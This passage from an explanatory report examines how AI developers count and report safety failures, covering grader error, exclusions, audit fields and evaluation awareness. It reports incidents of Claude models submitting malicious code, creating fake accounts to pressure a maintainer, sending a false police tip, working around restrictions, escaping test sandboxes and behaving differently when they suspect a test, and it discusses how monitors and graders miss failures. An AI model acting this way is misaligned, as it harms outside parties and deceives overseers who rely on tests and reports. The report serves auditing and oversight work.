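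*The DSA's Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) analysed all 353 million records that eight large social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. It compared them with the platforms' own reports and found that a considerable share of the data was inconsistent, with the most inconsistencies at X, formerly Twitter. It also found that the database's categories did not fully suit what the platforms had to report. Some mismatches may therefore come from a badly designed form rather than an attempt to mislead.

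Both accounts come from the platforms, so perfect agreement between them would show only that a company had been consistent. Still, the researchers did find mismatches. They needed the EU's individual records to do this, so nobody will be able to repeat their study with California's annual totals.

### Two incidents involving Claude

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity test on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had internet access, and its cyber safeguards were off. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute said in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

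This would probably not be a critical safety incident under SB 53. Nobody was injured, and the rule on deception covers only a model that deceives its developer, whereas Claude deceived an outsider. An auditor could use the software project's records to confirm what code the model submitted and when, and could ask the service that hosted the fake accounts to confirm who they contacted, but would need the test logs to confirm the model's instructions and the state of its safeguards. The institute and Anthropic both had reputations to protect, so Anthropic's harsh description of its own model is more credible than a mild one would have been.

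On 9 October Anthropic disclosed a wider set of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, usually by working around a restriction. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

In one of these cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times. Their objection doesn't contradict Anthropic's description of the impact, because even a false tip that does little damage can deserve a prompt warning.

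The police website's records could confirm the tip's text and time of arrival. But the tip had been marked as spam, so an auditor who searched only the tips that detectives followed up would have missed it. Someone reading the spam folder would have had no obvious way to tell that an AI model wrote the tip. To find such cases, an auditor has to start with the developer's logs and then ask each website's owner what arrived. California's 15-day deadline would not have prevented the delay, because the false tip caused no injury and the 15 days start only at discovery.

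### Has a developer deliberately reclassified an incident?

No one has publicly documented a case in which a developer of general-purpose AI deliberately moved an incident into a less serious category. Cruise's false report comes close, but it concerned a self-driving car and did not change the crash's category.

Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a model that had reached the company's "high" category for cybersecurity risk without the safeguards that category required. If the accusation is true, OpenAI broke its own rules but did not move the model to a lower category.

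The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that reclassification doesn't happen. The reports to the state are confidential, and no outsider has systematically reviewed the events that developers decided not to report. In Los Angeles and Milwaukee, outsiders found the misfiled assaults only because they could read descriptions of individual cases. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the chair of the California Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

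### What outside auditors would need

Some outsiders may soon get that access. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The commitment is voluntary, and minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until a month after that. California has also passed laws to create a framework for independent AI audits and a public register of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

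A company that hires its own auditor can also restrict what the auditor examines, as OpenAI did with METR and Redwood. The contract should therefore guarantee access to at least these fields for every event that the company's staff or monitoring software flagged:

| Field | What it would let an auditor check |
|---|---|
| Times of the event, its detection and each report | Delays, and events left pending |
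| Every category assigned, with the person, time and reason | Later downgrades |
| Test plan and active safeguards, recorded before the test | Claims that a test was designed to elicit the behaviour |
| User's instructions and the agent's full log | Whether the cause was misuse or malfunction |
| Outside organisations affected | Whether their records agree with the company's |
| Number of agents, and the rule for grouping their actions | Merging and splitting |
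| Number of sessions and hours of agent activity | Whether incidents became more common per use |
| Decision not to report, with the reason | Incidents left out of the count |

The last field matters most, for the same reason that an audit of serious assaults has to include files marked minor. Suppose a company flags 2,000 events in a year, reports 10 and dismisses 1,990. An auditor re-reads a random 300 of the dismissed events and agrees with every dismissal. The true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, so the company might have missed about 20 incidents, twice as many as it reported. The auditor should therefore also read every dismissed event in which an agent reached an outside system or altered its own log.

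## Failure counts in AI safety evaluations

In a safety evaluation, the developer both creates and records the events. It puts a model in test situations, counts how often the model does something harmful, and publishes the rate. It usually also chooses the *grader*, which is the person, program or AI model that decides whether an output counts as a failure. No hospital or police force keeps a second record of these events. Developers use the results to decide whether a model is ready for release. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on tests someone built.

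### How a failure rate is built

An evaluation starts with *test cases*, such as a request for help with a weapon or a coding task that tempts an agent to break a rule. Models respond differently each time, so evaluators often repeat each case. Each attempt is a *run*, and its full record is a *transcript*. Evaluators drop runs that went wrong for technical reasons, such as a server crash. The grader then labels the rest, often on a severity scale, and runs at or above some point on the scale count as failures:

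failure rate = runs graded as failures / (all runs − excluded runs)

A harmful run can drop out of the failure count at almost every step of an evaluation. Suppose a developer runs each of 200 cases five times, and the model does something harmful in 100 of the 1,000 runs. The table shows what the developer would publish after various choices, each made separately.

| Choice | Calculation | Published rate |
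|---|---|---|
| None | 100 / 1,000 | 10% |
| Label 30 of the harmful runs "borderline" | 70 / 1,000 | 7% |
| Exclude 40 runs as technical errors, 25 of them harmful | 75 / 960 | 7.8% |
| Use a new grader that misses 20 harmful runs | 80 / 1,000 | 8% |
| Use a new severity scale that puts 55 harmful runs below the threshold | 45 / 1,000 | 4.5% |
| Add 1,000 runs on easier cases, 10 of them harmful | 110 / 2,000 | 5.5% |

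The model's behaviour on the original cases is the same in every row. Any of these choices may be reasonable. For example, a run that crashed before the model did anything provides no evidence about the model. But an agent that breaks out of its test environment may also crash the run, and excluding that run removes the behaviour the test was meant to detect. An auditor should therefore read the excluded runs and check whether the share of excluded runs differs between models.

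The failure rate also depends on whether it is measured per response, run, case or task. If the 100 harmful runs came from 60 of the 200 cases, the model failed in 10% of runs but failed at least once in 30% of cases. In its assessment of the Mythos 5.1 model, Anthropic reported that some unwanted actions occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is a single response, and an agent may produce hundreds of them during one task. If a task takes 200 completions, an action that occurs in one completion in 10,000 will occur in about 2% of tasks.

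According to the same assessment, an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its sandbox to read files it should not have reached. Anthropic rated this as low severity. Readers can disagree with that rating because Anthropic disclosed the event instead of only counting it in a total.

A test can also define failure badly. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* describes Anthropic's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. The model would score well on a test that rewards refusals but would fail to direct a person in crisis toward help.

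### When the grader changes

Large evaluations produce more transcripts than people can read, so AI models do much of the grading. A grader's *sensitivity* is the share of real failures it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of acceptable runs it passes.

Suppose a grader with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity flags 5% of 10,000 runs. The developer then switches to a grader with 50% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and the model doesn't change.

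| | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures among 10,000 runs | 385 | 385 |
| Real failures flagged | 308 | 192 |
| Acceptable runs flagged by mistake | 192 | 96 |
| Published failure rate | 5.0% | 2.9% |

The published rate falls by more than 40%. The new grader produces fewer false positives, which a developer might sincerely consider an improvement, but it also misses half of the real failures.

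The figure of 385 comes from a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. If *θ* is the true failure rate, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity, the grader will flag a share

*p* = *Se* × *θ* + (1 − *Sp*)(1 − *θ*)

The first part is the real failures it catches, and the second is the false alarms. Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

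*θ* = (*p* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

Here that is (0.05 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1), or about 3.8%.

When failures are rare, the corrected failure rate depends heavily on the grader's specificity. If the old grader's specificity were 97% instead of 98%, the same flagged rate would imply a true rate of 2.6%. At 99%, it would imply 5.1%. The correction can also produce a negative rate. A grader with 98% specificity should flag about 2% of runs by mistake, so if it flags only 1.5%, the formula gives −0.6%. A negative result is due to chance, an incorrect specificity figure, or both.

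Developers have to estimate both error rates by having people grade a sample of transcripts. Suppose they use 100 known failures and 500 known acceptable runs. The standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

√[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *θ*²*Se*(1 − *Se*)/*n*₁ + (1 − *θ*)²*Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*n*₂] / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

where *n* is the number of runs, *n*₁ the number of known failures and *n*₂ the number of known acceptable runs. With 10,000 runs, the 95% interval goes from about 2.2% to 5.5%. If the developers knew the grader's error rates exactly, it would go from 3.3% to 4.4%. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the 600 transcripts that people graded, and running the test another 10,000 times would barely help. The people may also make mistakes or disagree, as the pathologists in Maryland did.

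### What research on scoring has found

The correction also assumes that a grader makes errors at the same rate on every model. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) tested this kind of assumption for AI models that grade other models' outputs for safety. Changing only the style of the outputs could raise a grader's miss rate on harmful outputs by up to 24 percentage points. Some graders missed every harmful output that was designed to fool them.

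A new model could therefore get a better score from an unchanged grader because it writes differently from the old one. In the example above, if sensitivity fell from 80% to 56%, the flagged rate would fall from 5% to 4.1% even if the model failed just as often. Developers need to remeasure a grader's errors for each new model.

Scoring rules matter just as much in tests of *jailbreaks*, which are attempts to trick a model into breaking its safety rules. Evaluators report an *attack success rate*, but some count every attempt, while others count an attack as successful if any of several attempts works. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

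1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

An attack that works 1% of the time succeeds at least once in 50 attempts about 39% of the time. The second figure is more relevant when an attacker can keep trying. In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue that published comparisons of attack success rates often do not support the conclusions drawn from them, because the rates measure different things. Ryan reports Anthropic's warning that scores may depend on whether questions are multiple-choice or open-ended, and on the order of the answer options.

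### Connecting old results to new ones

A developer that improves its grader can apply both the old and new versions to both models' transcripts, rather than keep using the old one forever. Suppose the new model's true failure rate is 3.0%, compared with 3.8% for the old model, and the graders have the error rates given earlier.

| | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| Old model's transcripts | 5.0% | 2.9% |
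| New model's transcripts | 4.3% | 2.5% |

A developer that graded each model only once, with the grader in use at the time, would report that the failure rate had halved, from 5.0% to 2.5%. With either grader applied to both models, the fall is only about 14%. The true fall is 22%. Both graders understate it because each produces nearly the same number of false alarms for both models. The Rogan–Gladen correction would remove those false alarms from the estimates.

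For this check to be possible, the developer has to keep old transcripts, including those of excluded runs, and know which ones are relevant. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts of runs in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts, in which the company later found a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged, and found no other cases as severe.

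The wider search found all four known incidents again. This is reassuring but not a strong test of the search's sensitivity, because a search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16.

When a developer adopts a new severity scale, it needs to grade one set of transcripts on both the old and new scales. Readers can then see how many runs that used to count as serious now count as moderate. Public Health England provided similar information when it published the number of deaths its new definition removed from the count.

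Outsiders can also audit the transcripts by re-coding them, including borderline and excluded runs, without seeing the model's name or the original grade. In the example of 10,000 runs, the old grader missed 77 failures among 9,500 passes, so a random sample of 300 passes would contain only two or three missed failures. As in Los Angeles, auditors should sample suspicious cases more heavily, such as passes where an agent touched a restricted file.

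An outsider has to rerun the test on the released model to find problems with the cases or with how the developer ran them, because grading the same transcripts again cannot reveal these. The blogger thezvi writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the released model. Results from an early version may differ from the developer's even if both are accurate.

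### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and each published its findings that August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some of their models' external safeguards for the tests.

Some of the results are more credible than a company's praise of its own products, because rivals have little reason to flatter each other. Anthropic found that o3 behaved about as well as the Claude models or better in many of its tests, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI reported that the Claude models resisted some kinds of manipulation well but did worse than o3 and o4-mini on its jailbreak tests.

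OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy also show why the denominator matters. The Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini refused far fewer and made more false statements. Consider two invented models that each face 1,000 questions:

| | Cautious model | Bold model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions refused | 700 | 100 |
| Questions answered | 300 | 900 |
| Wrong answers | 90 | 270 |
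| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 9% | 27% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions answered | 30% | 30% |

The cautious model makes a third as many false statements because it answers fewer questions, but the answers it does give are no more reliable. A developer could honestly publish the rate of false statements per question asked or per question answered, and readers need the number of refusals to interpret either one.

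The exercise did not check either company's published failure rates. Each company used its own tests, so there was no comparable subset from which to calculate a divergence ratio. The testers were also more familiar with their own models and how to run them. In a closer check, OpenAI would have run Anthropic's test cases on Claude and graded the transcripts independently, and Anthropic would have done the same with OpenAI's test cases and models.

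### From 39% to 3.1%

A recent result from Anthropic helps show what an outsider would need to detect reclassification. Before releasing Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, the company tested it in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Most of the tasks were impossible without escaping the sandbox. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files placed outside the sandbox.

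| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Mythos 5.2 very probably did behave differently from Mythos 5 in this test. If each model faced 1,800 scenarios once, chance cannot explain the fall from 39% for Mythos 5 to 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, though it could easily explain the difference between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2. For scoring changes to explain the whole fall, the grader would have had to miss about 92% of Mythos 5.2's escapes, which is hard to believe because an escape usually leaves a trace in a log. To get the same result by excluding runs, Anthropic would have had to drop about 667 of 702 escapes, or more than a third of all runs.

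An outsider would still need several things to accept the size of the change and to know what it means.

| What an outsider would need | What it would help to rule out |
|---|---|
| The scenarios each model faced | Easier cases for the newer model |
| Runs and exclusions for each model | Escapes dropped as technical errors |
| The exact rule for counting an escape, and full logs | Escapes by a route that the rule does not cover |
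| Both models' transcripts graded with one grader | A change in the grader |
| The grader's error rates on each model | Failures that are harder to spot in the newer model |
| Whether training included similar scenarios | Good behaviour limited to this kind of test |
| How often each model suspected a test, and what it did then | Good behaviour limited to tests in general |

Anthropic may already hold all of this, and may have graded every model in the same way. The last two rows are the hardest to settle because they concern how the model behaves elsewhere. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that outsiders can hardly tell whether training has merely taught models to game the published tests of alignment (how well a model's behaviour fits its developer's intentions). Regrading the test results would not reveal this, just as regrading an exam would not reveal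 that a student had memorised the answers.

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking separately what an evaluation measured and what claims it supports. Here Anthropic measured how often the models used certain credentials and files in a weakened sandbox. The result is strong evidence that Mythos 5.2 does this much less often than Mythos 5 under those conditions, and weaker evidence that it is less likely to break rules in general.

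### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

An outsider with access to private material can answer some of these questions. In October 2026 METR reviewed part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Its argument combined several claims, including that the models were unlikely to be very good at causing harm covertly, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage.

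In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

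They could therefore stop agreeing as models improve, even if failure rates stay low. Anthropic has already acknowledged some change in that direction. According to thezvi, its assessment of Mythos 5.2 found stronger covert capabilities than before, though not strong enough to overturn the company's argument.

Examples that were left out of the public report led METR's reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring, one of the main safeguards, was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Details of how a model evades monitoring could help people misuse it, so the omission doesn't show that the company was trying to look better.

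Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on the company's internal report, without regrading transcripts or rerunning tests. Like Smith and Purtell's study of New York's police controls, the review relied largely on the institution's own account. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change any conclusions during the publication process. The review came before Mythos 5.2, so it is not evidence for or against the 3.1% figure.

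METR's access has since improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give a METR team "employee-like" access, and that outside evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Critics still doubt whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). In November METR published a separate report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Access helps evaluators make better-informed judgements, but other people can check those judgements only if they can also see the evidence.

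### Models that suspect a test

Even an outsider with full access has to deal with *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test will fail less often in the test than in real use. Help Net Security reports that the outputs of Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which share an underlying model, included suspicions of being tested more often than those of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic said this made their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's similar finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, while performing similarly on most alignment tests.

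Estimates of how often models suspect a test also depend on the scoring rule. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator examine signs of the model's internal states in each audit transcript, and a judge then scored the evidence from 1 to 10. Scores of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test was linked to a specific choice the model made. A model that recognised a test but did nothing differently would score 5 or less. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) used a broader measure and found that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

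The difference between 43% and 96% matters a great deal for the sandbox result. If the model suspects a test in a share *a* of runs, the overall failure rate *F* is

*F* = *a* × *F*ₛ + (1 − *a*) × *F*ᵤ

where *F*ₛ is the failure rate when it suspects a test and *F*ᵤ the rate when it doesn't. In the worst case, the model never fails when it is suspicious, so all the failures come from the remaining runs and *F*ᵤ is *F* / (1 − *a*).

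| Share of runs with suspicion | Highest possible failure rate in the other runs |
|---|---|
| None | 3.1% |
| 43% | 5.4% |
| 96% | 78% |

If the share were 43%, Mythos 5.2 would still look far better than Mythos 5. If it were 96%, the test would provide almost no evidence of how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. Neither share comes from the sandbox test, and the worst case is unlikely because models sometimes misbehave even when they suspect a test. But cheema objects that Anthropic has published little or no estimate of how awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, so readers cannot tell where the true result falls between these limits.

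A second team that independently reruns the same scenarios will probably trigger the same suspicions and get the same low rate. Agreement between the two results would help rule out a faulty grader or selective exclusions, but not the error caused by suspicion.

Comparing runs in which a model suspects a test with runs in which it doesn't is useful, but it doesn't by itself isolate the effect of suspicion, because the scenarios that look most artificial may also tempt the model most, or least. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs of the UK institute's July test. When the institute replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less and said more often that they were being tested, so the drop in attacks could come from better conduct, greater suspicion or both.

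A better experiment would change only the signs that the model is being tested. Evaluators could write two versions of the same task, one with obvious signs of a test and one copied closely from real work, and assign them at random. If the failure rate is the same in both, awareness of being tested probably matters little, provided that the realistic version lowers suspicion. Researchers with access to a model's internals can also suppress the signals associated with suspicion. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. Because this may disturb other parts of the model, the experiment also needs a comparison in which researchers alter unrelated signals by the same amount.

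Auditors can check records of real use without having to build a convincing test. An auditor who reads 3,000 randomly chosen agent tasks and finds no unauthorised access can be fairly confident that it happens in fewer than about one task in 1,000. But few ordinary tasks put a model under as much pressure as Anthropic's sandbox did, so the auditor should also sample tasks in which a restriction made it harder for the agent to reach its goal.
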